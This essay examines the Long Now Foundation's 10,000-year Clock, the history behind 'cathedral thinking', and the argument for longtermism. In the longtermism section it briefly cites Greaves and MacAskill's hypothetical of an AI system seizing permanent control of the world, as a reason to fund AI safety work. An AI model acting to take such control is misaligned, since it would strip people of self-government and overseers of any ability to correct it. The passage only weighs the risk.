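# The Long Now, cathedral thinking and the long-term stewardship of AI

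## The Long Now Foundation, its Clock and its idea of time

The Long Now Foundation is a nonprofit cultural institution in San Francisco that promotes long-term thinking and responsibility. The writer Stewart Brand, the computer designer Danny Hillis and a group of their friends founded it in 1996. Its best-known project is the Clock of the Long Now, a mechanical clock that Hillis designed to run for 10,000 years and that engineers are installing inside a mountain in West Texas. The "long now" is the idea of the present as a period of about 20,000 years, half of it past and half still to come. It is often discussed alongside cathedral thinking, which means committing to work that will be finished or bring benefits only after the people who begin it have died, and longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. All three ideas are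 relevant to decisions about artificial intelligence, where companies work to schedules of months and the results may last far longer.

### From an email to a foundation

Hillis became known for the Connection Machine, a supercomputer that ran many processors in parallel. In 1994, according to the Long Now Foundation's timeline, he started an email conversation with friends about a very slow machine. *Wired* published the idea the next year. Hillis (1995), in *The Millennium Clock*, complained that the future had been shrinking by one year per year for his entire life. People had talked about the year 2000 when he was a child, and they were still talking about it in the 1990s. He blamed the three zeros in the date and the curves of population, carbon dioxide and computer memory, which all seemed to shoot upwards just after the turn of the century into a "Singularity" that nobody could see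 past. His remedy was a clock that would tick once a year, move its century hand once every hundred years and send out a cuckoo every millennium.

One of the friends, the musician Brian Eno, named it the Clock of the Long Now. Another, the corporate futurist Peter Schwartz, argued for 10,000 years as the span of the whole project. Brand thought the Clock would need an organization to care for it, and in 1996 he incorporated one as Clock/Library, which became the Long Now Foundation in 1997. The founding board also included Kevin Kelly of Wired, the investor Esther Dyson and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

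Sources disagree about when Hillis first had the idea. The anthropologist Vincent Ialenti's *Keeping Time Into The Great Beyond* (2022) gives 1986, and the 10,000 Year Clock website gives 1989. In a 2016 interview for Web of Stories' *The Clock of the Long Now*, Hillis put it "sometime in the 1990s". Only the dates of the email, the essay and the incorporation are documented.

### What the long now is

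The Long Now Foundation's website distinguishes three lengths of the present. "Now" covers three days: yesterday, today and tomorrow. "Nowadays" covers thirty years: the last decade, this one and the next. "The long now" covers 20,000 years, from 8000 BCE to 12000 CE, with the year 2000 in the middle. The Foundation writes years with five digits (02026 for 2026) to match this timescale.

Schwartz chose 10,000 years because the last ice age ended and farming began about that long ago, followed by towns, cities and everything people usually call civilization. He then proposed that people develop an equal perspective on the future. Hillis gave the same reason in the Web of Stories interview, saying that we ought to have a future as big as our history. The past gives a human scale to what would otherwise be just a large round number, since fragments of pots have survived that long.

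The symmetry between the last 10,000 years and the next 10,000 is a choice, though, not a forecast. In *The Clock of the Long Now*, an interview with the literary agent John Brockman, Brand (1998) said that it depends on counting time arithmetically instead of exponentially. Someone who measures time by how much changes would not accept that the two periods are the same size, because a few decades of fast technology could hold more novelty than the whole Bronze Age. Brand deliberately counted in calendar years because he thought the exponential view turned the future into a "black hole" for which nobody could feel responsible.

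### How the Clock keeps time

In *The Clock Of The Long Now*, David Rooney, writing as curator of time at London's Science Museum, sets out the rules the designers gave themselves. With occasional maintenance, the Clock should show the correct time for 10,000 years. People with Bronze Age technology should be able to maintain it, and a careful observer should be able to work out how it runs just by looking. Later generations should be able to improve it, and the same design should work at any size from a tabletop model to a monument.

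The clock now in Texas does not fit the Bronze Age rule well. *Time in the 10,000-Year Clock* (Hillis, Seaman and colleagues, 2011) lists titanium, ceramics, quartz, sapphire and a corrosion-resistant steel among the clock's materials, and no Bronze Age smith could make a spare part from any of them. The design seems to rely more on durable parts than on easily replaced ones. Hillis says that the clock needs no lubrication and has no scheduled maintenance, and that engineers ran the mechanisms through 10,000 years' worth of cycles on test equipment (*Danny Hillis answers frequently asked questions about the 10,000-year clock*, February 2024).

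The timekeeping combines two sources with opposite faults. A pendulum keeps going in any weather but slowly drifts. The sun does not drift in this way, but clouds can hide it. As Hillis and colleagues describe it, the Clock lets the pendulum run and uses the sun to correct it:

1. The pendulum completes a cycle every ten seconds. After thirty cycles the Clock advances by one five-minute tick. The pendulum should stay accurate to within 800 milliseconds a day, which adds up to just under five minutes, or about one tick, in a year.

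2. A cam, a rotating metal part whose carved surface stores a table of numbers, adds a seasonal correction. Time by the actual sun runs ahead of or behind steady clock time by an amount that varies over about half an hour in the course of a year.

3. At solar noon a beam of light enters the mountain and heats a sealed chamber of air, and the rising pressure drives a piston. If the Clock is more than a tick out, the piston adds or removes one tick. It never moves more than one tick in a day.

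An error of one hour therefore takes at least twelve sunny days to fix. The method works as long as the drift stays below twelve hours, because beyond that the Clock would correct itself towards the wrong day's noon. Twelve hours is 144 ticks, so at a drift of one tick a year the Clock could go about 144 years without sun, which fits the engineers' claim that it could recover from more than a century of overcast skies. After a longer period without sun, the calendar might be some days out, but the Clock would still return to the correct time of day.

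A harder problem is that nobody can predict exactly how the Earth will turn. Its rotation is slowing by about 1.8 milliseconds per day per century. Over 10,000 years this would put a perfectly steady clock 3.8 days out of step with the sun, and ice ages or melting ice caps could change the rate enough to make the count uncertain by 37 days in either direction. That matters because a prism has to aim the noon light down a 500-foot shaft, and the right angle depends on the time of year. So the cam makes the prism search. Twelve times a year it sweeps across the whole range of angles where the sun might be, and the range widens as the centuries pass. (Hillis's 2024 account has the light reaching the chamber only around the summer solstice, so the design may have changed since. One correction a year would still be enough.)

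The Clock is powered by the difference in temperature between day and night, which winds a weight. This is enough to keep the Clock running but not to move its dials. Hillis wanted people to wind the Clock, but he also wanted it to survive without them. His solution, which he calls a breakthrough, is that the Clock always keeps the time but shows it only when a visitor supplies the energy. The display shows the date of the last visit until the next visitor turns the mechanism to bring the sun, moon and stars up to the present. After a long gap this could take many hours.

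Eno composed the melody generator for the Clock's chimes. Ten bells can ring in 3,628,800 different orders (10!), and ten thousand years of the Gregorian calendar contain about 3,652,425 days. At one new order a day, the bells would go about 9,935 years before repeating, 65 years short of the full span. Nine bells would start repeating in under 1,000 years and eleven after about 109,000, so ten comes closest to 10,000 years. In practice the orders will last longer, because the chimes ring only after visitors have wound them or when the Clock has built up spare energy.

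### Money, construction and care

Hillis's team finished the first prototype, about eight feet tall, moments before midnight on December 31, 1999. Its date display changed from 01999 to 02000 and it chimed twice. It is now in the Science Museum. Also in 1999, the Foundation bought 180 acres of mountain in eastern Nevada for the full-size version, but the Clock went to Texas, where Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, offered money and a mountain he owned. The Texas machine began as a practice clock for Nevada, but it needed such good materials and so much difficult tunnelling that it became the real one.

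Reports usually put Bezos's contribution at $42 million, the figure Fortune (2018) gave when he released a video of the installation. The total is probably higher. Hillis says the underground space cost more than the Clock itself and that nobody yet knows the final sum.

The schedule has slipped as well. Construction at the site began in 2010. In 2018 GeekWire quoted Alexander Rose, then the Foundation's executive director, as expecting about another year of installation and a year of commissioning. In February 2024 Hillis expected the Clock to be "fully operational in the next few years", with several years of fine tuning. InternetUA's *Годинник на 10 000 років* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from June, describes engineers as still installing the mechanism, but it relies on the 2011 engineering paper and has no new information from the site. Hillis's statement is the better guide, and it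 suggests that the Clock is close to running but has no opening date or settled plan for visits.

What will happen to the Clock afterwards is a more serious question for stewardship, which means caring for something on behalf of others, including people not yet born. In his 1995 essay Hillis wrote that corrosion and power were minor difficulties and that "the real problem is people", because they scrap objects that do not matter to them and eventually destroy objects that have become symbols. He thought that things survive by being large and worthless, like Stonehenge, or by getting lost. That is partly why the Clock sits in a desert at the end of a hard climb. Douglas Carlston, another founding board member, warned in the 1990s that an institution able to look after the Clock for 10,000 years might be harder to design than the Clock itself. The Foundation has not solved this problem. According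 to Hillis, it has never spent its own funds on building the clocks, and it has not taken on the ownership or maintenance of the one in Texas, which would need more money than it has and a different kind of organization. The Texas clock does not yet have a publicly named long-term caretaker.

### Brand's argument for a clock and a library

Brand published *The Clock of the Long Now* in 1999, and the Foundation describes the book as a kind of founding manifesto. He had made its core argument the previous autumn in a short statement, the Long Now Foundation's *The Clock and Library Projects*. He wrote that civilization was "revving itself into a pathologically short attention span" and suggested four possible causes: accelerating technology, markets with short horizons, democracies that look only to the next election, and the distractions of multitasking. He wanted a corrective that would encourage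 people to take responsibility over centuries.

Brand wanted an object rather than a policy or a research institute because he thought people need to be able to picture a long future before they will act for it, and that icons change what people can picture. His model was the photograph of the whole Earth from space, for which he had campaigned in the 1960s. He credited it with setting off the ecology movement, and he hoped the Clock would have a similar effect on how people think about time. He told Brockman that once people were comfortable thinking about what they wanted for the world in 10,000 years, they would probably do other things too, such as putting more money into schools.

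The precedent is weaker than Brand made it sound. His evidence is mostly that the movement took off about a year after the picture became famous. But Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* had alarmed the American public about pesticides years earlier, in 1962, and a photograph that appears when a movement is already growing may be more a symbol of it than a cause.

The library was meant to hold the content for which the Clock provided the context. It could look after scientific studies that run for centuries, or keep a "Responsibility Record" of policy decisions with long-term consequences, so that people in the future could check who had decided what. It has mostly turned into separate projects, including the Rosetta Disk, an archive of human languages, and Long Bets, a register of public wagers about the future.

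The most influential part of the book is a diagram of pace layers. Brand proposed that a robust civilization has six of these layers, which change at different speeds. From fastest to slowest, they are fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. The fast layers try things out, and most of what they try disappears. The slow layers absorb what works and keep the civilization stable when something goes wrong. A society needs the fast layers to keep learning and the slow ones to remember what it has learned. In his chapter *Pace Layering*, Brand writes that a civilization "finds its surest health" in the friction between layers, because each layer corrects the others.

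Trouble comes when one layer forces its speed on the rest. Brand's book gives the example of the Soviet Union, whose government ignored the limits set by culture and nature below it and forced commerce and the arts above it to move at the pace of five-year plans. The government cut itself off from the support of the slow layers and the inventions of the fast ones, which in Brand's view doomed it.

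This is a thin explanation of the Soviet collapse, and the model offers no way to weigh it against rival explanations such as military spending or oil prices. Brand has been candid about this weakness, joking to an audience that the diagram is "a data free document" (Brand and Saffo, 2015, *Pace Layers Thinking*). He adapted it from the architect Frank Duffy's account of how the parts of a building wear out at different rates, and settled the labels after a talk with Eno in 1996. Designers, software engineers and managers have since used it. It works best as a checklist for asking which slow thing a fast change depends on, but it cannot predict how much speed a given layer can tolerate.

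### Does the Clock change anything?

Hillis acknowledges in Discover's *Time Machine* that many people think the project is a waste of time. Ialenti collects several critics who think it is worse than that. The philosopher Michelle Bastian wrote in 2012 that the Clock draws attention away from the other clock Bezos was building, the one that governs Amazon's one-click orders and hurried warehouse shifts. In 2020 the political scientist David Karpf condemned the Clock in Wired, which had first published Hillis's idea, as a "Gilded Age distraction" and as art for and by the very rich. On this view, the Clock lets wealthy technologists feel responsible for the distant future while their companies carry on as before.

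In The Conversation's *Why a 10,000 year clock is being built under a mountain* (2018), the philosopher Graeme Forbes argues that 10,000 years is too long. Railways, countries and institutions give people's values their context, and they all disappear from view at that distance, so people may become indifferent instead of caring more. He would rather people thought in decades and centuries, as they do in an old Cambridge college.

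Hillis defends the Clock by arguing that humanity has plenty of objects that stretch the imagination backwards, such as the pyramids, and almost none that stretch it forwards. Science fiction offers particular futures, whereas the Clock leaves the future open. He concedes that people can get much of the benefit just from hearing the Clock's story, but says the real machine adds weight. The case for spending money on the Clock depends on that added weight, because a story costs nothing. In 1995 the magician Teller suggested making a convincing film about building and hiding the Clock, without actually building it.

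When Ialenti camped in Nevada with Long Now supporters, they told him that the Clock was a "piece of theater" and that even hostile articles showed it was working, since the critics were now arguing about what one generation leaves to another. That reply is too convenient, because if praise, anger and boredom all count as success, no reaction could count as failure. Ialenti has a stronger argument about scale. The Clock's $42 million is less than half the budget of the film *The Smurfs 2*, so the project has hardly deprived climate policy of funds.

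There is very little evidence on whether the Clock changes how people think or act. Hillis once set a target that could in principle be measured. Longreads' *Chimes at Midnight* (2025) quotes him as saying the Clock would be worth building if it inspired ten percent of Silicon Valley's engineers to spend ten percent of their time on long-range problems. When asked in 2024 what difference the Clock had made, he did not mention that target. He said that people often tell him it made them take 10,000 years seriously for the first time, that it has begun to appear in children's books, and that others are designing their own clocks. The Foundation's talks also reached more than 100,000 listeners and viewers a month by 2017. But people who seek out Hillis or download a lecture on long-term thinking were probably already interested. Scientific American described the project in its early days as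 being as much a sociological experiment as a timepiece, but neither Hillis nor Ialenti cites any study that compares what people decide with and without exposure to the Clock. Hillis intends a visit to the Clock to stretch people's sense of time, but it is not yet open to the public.

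## Cathedral thinking and whether the cathedrals support it

Cathedral thinking is about a particular project, whereas the long now is about the span of time people keep in mind. Someone can think about the next 10,000 years without wanting any particular thing to exist at the end of them, but a cathedral builder has to work out how to get a cathedral built when the job may take longer than a lifetime. *Aspiring vision*, an article in *Transform*, a magazine for environmental professionals, describes past groups that began large projects knowing that most of the benefits would go to later generations. The Clock fits this description only partly, since Hillis expects to see it running himself.

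Anyone who practices cathedral thinking assumes that the goal will stay worth pursuing, that one generation can hand the work to the next, that the successors will want to carry on, and that they can repair early mistakes. People who cite the medieval cathedrals as proof that all this can hold for centuries overestimate how much the history of the buildings supports them.

### Where the phrase comes from

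The phrase was in use by July 2007, when a blog post called *cathedral thinking* applied it to Washington National Cathedral. The post counts 198 years from 1792, when planners set aside land for a national church, to the cathedral's completion in 1990. But nothing more happened until planners revived the idea in 1891, and construction ran from 1907 to 1990. Most of the people who started the work died before it was finished, but those 83 years are less than half of the post's total.

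Businesses adopted the phrase early. In *Cathedral Thinking*, a history of the Cathedral of Saint Paul in Minnesota, Morgan (2015) writes that the phrase had been in use for some years, more at companies such as Duke Energy and Ford than in churches.

Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate activist, brought cathedral thinking to a much larger audience on April 16, 2019, the day after fire destroyed the roof of Notre-Dame in Paris. She was speaking to members of the European Parliament in Strasbourg, at a special meeting of the environment committee, according to the South China Morning Post's *Forget Brexit and focus on climate change*. In the transcript published as *Cathedral Thinking*, Thunberg (2019) first told them she wanted them to panic and warned of an irreversible chain reaction around 2030. She then called for cathedral thinking, by which she meant laying foundations before anyone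 knew all the details of the ceiling. A week later in London she used the better-known wording, "lay the foundation while we may not know exactly how to build the ceiling", which Gaulkin (2019) quotes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

Thunberg's version is about starting in a hurry with an incomplete plan. In *The Good Ancestor* (2020), the philosopher Roman Krznaric uses the phrase for something more patient, planning projects that extend beyond a human lifetime. It is one of his six ways to think long term. His examples include Ulm Minster in Germany, which was built between 1377 and 1890, and the sewers of Victorian London. Joseph Bazalgette's engineers built the main sewer system in less than twenty years, and Londoners benefited straight away. The system was far-sighted because it had spare capacity, which later generations used. So Krznaric's term covers projects built quickly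 to last as well as those built slowly.

### How long the cathedrals took

RealClearReligion's *Cathedral Thinking* (2026) gives the usual account that great cathedrals such as Chartres, Notre-Dame and St. Peter's often took centuries, and that their architects had to accept they would probably not live to see them finished. Chartres is a poor example, because masons built most of the present cathedral in about thirty years after a fire in 1194. At Salisbury, work began in 1220 and the bishop consecrated the main body in 1258, so a young apprentice who saw the work begin could have attended the consecration. The spire was a later addition.

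The Minnesota cathedral went up faster still. Contractors began the foundations in August 1906 and set the cross on the dome in May 1914, although decorating the interior took about another forty years. Morgan admires cathedral thinking but admits that the workmen, who earned about 22 cents an hour, "may not have had the mindset". But they scratched their names inside the dome, 190 feet above the floor, so they evidently wanted to be remembered.

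Cologne is the classic example of a cathedral that took centuries to build. Work began in 1248, and the clergy consecrated the choir in 1322. Building slowed, and by 1560 it had stopped for lack of money and interest, leaving the stump of a tower with a crane on top. Work resumed in 1842 and ended in 1880. The project spanned 632 years, but nobody was building for about 280 of them, and in 1700 it would have looked like a failure.

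A shortage of money explains much of this slowness. Medieval cathedral chapters seldom had the full cost in hand, so they built from yearly income and gifts and paused when these ran out. Money also ran short in Saint Paul in the 1850s, where Catholics had planned an earlier cathedral as a grand stone building. After the financial panic of 1857, they settled for a plain one and finished it the next year.

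A famous saying from Seville may be weaker evidence that builders had posterity in mind than it first appears. In 1401 the cathedral's planners supposedly resolved to build a church so great that "those who come after" would think them mad. Gerwitz (2019), in *Let Them Deem Us Mad*, looked for the source and found that the quoted phrase was probably a later embellishment. In the archdiocese's version, a priest reportedly said that people who saw the church finished would take its builders for madmen. He was boasting about its size, and he may have expected some of his younger colleagues to live to see it finished.

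Survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons only from the cases that lasted, strongly affects the argument for cathedral thinking. People who make the argument choose buildings that were both slow and eventually successful. They leave out quick ones like Salisbury and failures like the giant extension that Siena began in 1339 and gave up after the Black Death. Jonathan Thompson, a property developer with a master's degree in medieval history, asked in his TEDx talk *Cathedral Thinking is Dead. Long Live Cathedral Thinking* (2019) whether we have lost a capacity for long-term planning that was "so prevalent in the Middle Ages". The construction dates are at least as consistent with people starting something very large, hoping for the best and carrying on when they could afford to, so they don't show that such planning was prevalent.

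Medieval builders were willing to start work they might not finish, and the risk was tolerable because half a cathedral is useful. (Roughly) Daily's *Cathedrals are unfinished. It is just the nature of the beast* reports a comparison by Atif Ansar, who teaches the management of major projects at Oxford: a dam or bridge is useless until it is finished, but an unfinished cathedral is not a failure. The clergy of Cologne worshipped in their choir for more than five centuries before the towers were complete. The early generations therefore got a working church from their efforts, rather than giving everything to the future as the usual story implies.

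### Handing over, carrying on and repairing

Cologne does show that people can pick up a project after a very long gap. The nineteenth-century builders were lucky to have a large medieval drawing of the west front, which had turned up in two halves, one in Darmstadt in 1814 and the other in Paris two years later. Without it, they would have had to guess at the design. They finished the medieval design but didn't share its original purpose. The Prussian king who restarted the work was a Protestant, and many of his subjects wanted a monument to German unity.

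The handover was harder at the Sagrada Família in Barcelona. Construction began in 1882, and Antoni Gaudí took charge the following year. He first thought he could complete the church in about ten years if the money came in, and accepted only later, as his design grew, that he would not live to finish it. When he died in 1926 he left plaster models to guide his successors, but rioters smashed them in 1936, at the start of the Spanish Civil War. In 1965 a group of architects and artists, including Le Corbusier, publicly asked for the work to stop, partly because nobody could still be sure what Gaudí had wanted. The builders pieced the models together and continued building.

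In *CATHEDRAL PROJECTS*, Heffernan credits computer-aided design, laser cutting and automation with turning the Sagrada Família from a fantasy into a realistic project, and dates its consecration to 2010. Gaudí's generation could not have planned for those tools, or for the tourists who came to provide about 50 million euros a year. Construction could not continue safely among 16,000 visitors a day, but without them there was no money to build. In late 2025 the rising central tower made the Sagrada Família the tallest church in the world, though its main façade was still unfinished.

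Beauvais, in northern France, is the best test of whether later builders can repair early mistakes. Its builders aimed for the highest vaults of any Gothic cathedral and finished the choir in 1272. Part of it fell down twelve years later, and masons spent decades rebuilding it with extra piers. Their successors added a tower about 150 metres high in 1569, before there was a nave to help brace it, and the tower collapsed in 1573. They repaired the damage again, but nobody ever built the nave. So the mistakes at Beauvais could be repaired, but only by giving up the original goal. It was also obvious when the vaults fell that something had gone wrong, even though engineers still argue about the cause.

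Some long-term projects lose their purpose before they are finished. Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's minister, managed France's oak forests so that the navy would have timber for centuries. Laboratorium's *Centuries of Foresight* (2005) quotes the historian Fernand Braudel's remark that Colbert "had thought of everything except the steamship". The writer Damien Broderick (2001) recalled a similar case from Brand's book about the Clock, in which the Swedish parliament ordered an oak forest in 1869 for the navy of the 1990s. Long Finance's *'Maintenance Planning Over Millennia' or ‘How To Cash In A Forest’* looks at two such plantings and finds that in both cases technical change had removed the need for the wood long before the trees were ready. The foresters did their work correctly, but the plans failed because they assumed navies would still need wooden ships.

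### The Oxford oaks

Brand's favourite example of long-term planning also involves oaks. In *The Beams of New College*, a passage from his book *How Buildings Learn*, he tells how an entomologist found beetles in the huge oak beams of the dining hall at New College, Oxford. The college council didn't know where to get such timber, so they asked the college forester, who replied that his people had been wondering when someone would ask. The founders had planted a grove of oaks to replace the beams, and for five hundred years each forester had told the next to leave it alone. "That's the way to run a culture", Brand concludes. Hillis retold the story in the essay that introduced the Clock, and David Cameron, then British prime minister, repeated it in 2013.

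Brand got the story from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, and its details changed in the retelling. In a version from about 1980, which a blog reprinted in 2007, Bateson said that the college was founded in the late sixteenth century and that the beetles were discovered only five or ten years before he told the story. His beams were eighteen inches square and twenty feet long. Brand's are two feet square and forty-five feet long, so each contains four times as much wood. Brand's version is more accurate about the college's founding, which New College, Oxford, dates to 1379.

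The college calls the story "nonsense". Quiet Babylon's *On Oak Beams & Contingency Plans* quotes the college's account. In 1859 junior members told the fellows that the hall roof needed repair. In 1862 a senior fellow on the yearly inspection of the college's estates visited woods in Buckinghamshire and had the largest oaks cut down for beams. Nobody had reserved them for the hall. The foresters grew oak alongside hazel and ash, cutting back the hazel and ash every 20 to 25 years for poles and leaving the oaks for 150 years or more, until they were big enough for major construction.

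Rose (2008), in *The oak beams*, a short post for the Long Now Foundation, noted the college's denial but insisted, without saying how, that Brand had "chased it all down and verified it". The college's version is much more convincing because it has names and dates that do not fit the legend. The college bought the woods in 1441, about sixty years after its foundation. Atlas Obscura's *Oak Beams, New College Oxford*, which the Foundation helped to produce, adds that carpenters had already rebuilt the roof in 1786 using pitch pine, apparently because they could not get large oak. Trees in a protected grove would have been some four hundred years old by then, and the carpenters would have had reason to use them. The article accepts that there was probably no special grove and calls the story "perhaps apocryphal", but keeps its moral.

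The story's moral should change too. Quiet Babylon argues that the legendary plan was fragile, because one fire in the grove or one forester who died too soon would have ended it. In the real arrangement, the college had many oaks in different places and kept track of its woods with a yearly visit. The arrangement also did not depend on a forecast, because the oaks could be used for beams, ships or anything else that needed big timber. Carpenters relied on the same kind of stock when they rebuilt the roof and spire of Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire, using about 2,000 oaks from forests all over France. This is long-term stewardship, but it is hardly cathedral thinking, because the foresters had no final goal.

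### A library with a handover built in

Future Library, an artwork by the Scottish artist Katie Paterson, is unusual because its makers planned the handover from the start. *A Library to Die For* (Hill, 2026) describes how it works. In 2014 the project planted a thousand saplings in a forest outside Oslo. One author a year is supposed to contribute a manuscript, which stays sealed in a room at the city's main library until 2114, when the trees will supply paper to print the whole collection. At the 2026 ceremony Amitav Ghosh, whose grandson will be 89 when the collection is printed, handed over a text called "Letter to My Grandson".

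Paterson and the producer, Anne Beate Hovind, made formal arrangements for others to continue Future Library after them. The city of Oslo signed a contract to look after the forest and the room until 2114, and a trust chooses the authors and is responsible for keeping the work going, so the project does not depend on individual relationships. The public ceremony in the forest involves a new group of people every year. The Clock still lacks such a caretaker. Future Library is also fairly safe from early mistakes and from the risk that its goals become obsolete. If the trees burned, a later trust could buy paper, and if people no longer printed books, they could still read the manuscripts.

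The handover has not happened yet, so whether it will work is unknown. Hovind chairs the trust and Paterson is a member for life. When someone sprayed graffiti on the walls of the manuscript room, Hovind came with a sponge and bucket. Paterson says the project would not exist without Hovind. The hard part will come when both are gone and Oslo's councillors have to honour a contract that none of them signed.

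### Cathedrals, Babel and AI

People have applied the cathedral image to AI since at least 2019, when Goel (2019), who writes about workplace learning, asked readers to think at least seven generations ahead when making decisions about technologies such as AI. Taylor Black, who runs an AI institute at the Catholic University of America and also works in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer, used the image more prominently in September 2026. Catholic Standard's *‘Build cathedrals’ with AI* reports his talk at a symposium on AI and work.

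Black's advice was mostly about the next few years. He said that no leading company, including Microsoft, had much idea yet what the design principles for AI should be, so Catholic institutions should tell companies what they need while the conventions are still forming. He suggested that before answering an important question, an AI system might tell the person that it deserves more thought, or that it might propose a walk to someone who has been using it for hours. He also wanted people to work on business models before the industry settles on bad ones, as he thinks happened with websites funded by advertising.

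The cathedral is an awkward image for this argument. Black wants people to act now because early choices become hard to change, and his example of how much harm one such choice can do is infinite scroll, the design that keeps feeding users new content. Thunberg similarly told the politicians that what they were doing could soon "no longer be undone". Both took their image from buildings that people could leave unfinished for three centuries and then complete, but applied it to problems that they feared later generations would be unable to fix.

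Black's talk also mixed two tasks that the cathedral image tends to blur. One is building good things with AI, and the other is looking after the people who will live with it. His advice to strengthen parishes against loneliness and to notice when a chatbot replaces a coffee with a friend belongs to the second task, which has no completion date and may not involve building anything.

Pope Leo XIV leaned towards that second task in *Magnifica humanitas*, his first encyclical, or formal teaching letter. He presented it on May 25, 2026, at the Vatican, where he greeted Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026). Justine Toh, in *The Pope and Gandalf call us to create culture*, discusses two images from the letter. One is the Tower of Babel, which for Leo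 stands for what people may be building with AI when they are dazzled by its possibilities. The other comes from J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, where Gandalf says that nobody has to master all the tides of the world, but that people should root out the evil in the fields they know, "so that those who live after may have clean earth to till". Toh takes this as a call for slow, patient work on institutions and relationships.

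Babel is an awkward case for cathedral thinking because it fits the definition as well as Chartres does. It too was a vast project that its builders might have left to their descendants. Patience and sacrifice can also serve a bad goal, and successors who inherit a half-built tower are under some pressure to finish it. Gandalf's farmers, by contrast, leave clean soil, and the people who come after them can decide what to plant.

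## How far the Long Now led to longtermism

Longtermists offer a rule for deciding how much the distant future should count when it competes with the present, which neither the Clock nor a cathedral provides. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined the word "longtermism" at Oxford in 2017, according to *Why haven’t we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers. The Long Now Foundation was 21 years old by then, so its founders could have influenced the idea. Whether they did depends on what longtermists argue as well as on whom they read.

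### The argument for longtermism

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They define the far future as starting about 100 years from now. They measure near-term good by a charity that distributes malaria bednets and saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then need to find a use of $100 that does far more expected good after the next century, counting each possible benefit multiplied by its probability.

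The argument for longtermism starts from the premise that future people count. In a Next Big Idea Club summary of his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill writes, "Harm is harm whenever it occurs." Philosophers with a "person-affecting" view object that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. If humanity died out, the people who would have lived later would never exist, so they would not be worse off. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the case for preventing extinction may fail on such a view, so they give a different example. If a dictator or an AI system took permanent control of the world, many people would still live in the future, but they would live badly. Someone who sees no value in creating extra people can still want to prevent that. This is a good answer, but it makes the argument depend more on AI.

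They add that the number of future people may be very large, with a main estimate of at least 10²⁴, a trillion trillion. Most of that comes from small probabilities that people will settle space or that conscious digital beings will exist. A skeptic can fairly object that the whole argument should not depend on such speculation. So they repeat the calculation with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴. The last figure assumes ten billion lives per century on Earth for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts. Even then, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth as much as saving a million lives.

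None of this matters unless people today can predictably affect the far future, and the effects of most actions seem to fade like ripples. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some effects do not fade, because the world can settle into a state that lasts. Extinction is the clearest case, and permanent rule by an AI system is another. They estimate what $100 buys in lives saved, or in benefits worth as much:

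| Use of $100 | If 10²⁴ people are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the last column, only AI does better than bednets, and the AI figure has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion, carefully spent, would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. If both numbers were 0.001%, bednets would do better. They call that combination unreasonable but admit that the question is contentious.

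A deeper worry is that people may not know what matters. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have missed the value of speeding up science and might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by force. They reply that a choice can be rational given what people know at the time. That is true, but it would have been equally true of the medieval longtermists, so it defends the reasoning without giving a reason to expect good results. They also concede that their argument may depend on taking very small probabilities of enormous benefits at face value, which many people refuse to do.

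### Survival and discounting over 10,000 years

Arithmetic explains why people who think about very long periods end up worrying about existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's potential. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, the chance of surviving n years is the chance of surviving one year raised to the nth power. A yearly risk of 0.1% leaves a 90% chance of surviving a century and a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years. Over the 10,000 years for which Hillis designed the Clock, the chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0045% (roughly one in 22,000). For an even chance of surviving that long, the yearly risk has to be about 0.007%.

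The expected value of a benefit planned for the year 12000 is therefore its value multiplied by the chance that anyone will be alive to enjoy it. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, lowering that risk matters more than almost anything else about the plan.

The same arithmetic is awkward for longtermists. With a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average. At ten billion lives per century, that is 10¹¹ people, a thousandth of Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate. A commenter on the Forum post points out that a vast expected future and a lasting risk of extinction are "strongly in conflict". To believe in both the danger and the vast future, longtermists have to think the risk is unusually high now and will later fall greatly. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) takes its title from that idea.

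Discounting can reduce the value of far-future benefits to almost nothing. Economists often reduce the value of a later benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3%, a benefit 100 years away is worth about a nineteenth of the same benefit today, because 1.03¹⁰⁰ is roughly 19. After 500 years it is worth less than a two-millionth. After 10,000 years the divisor has 129 digits, which is too large for any of Greaves and MacAskill's population estimates to offset.

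Some reasons for discounting have nothing to do with when a person lives. Money can earn interest, and future people may be richer and need it less. They may also not exist, but the survival calculation already covers that. Longtermists object only to discounting welfare merely because it comes later. A 3% annual rate of that kind implies that preventing one death today is better than preventing 19 equally bad deaths in a century, which seems hard to justify. Greaves and MacAskill report that moral philosophers almost universally reject such discounting. Economists are more divided. In a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% agreed with a zero rate. This dispute matters because Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest positive rate would defeat their argument.

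### Was the Long Now a precursor?

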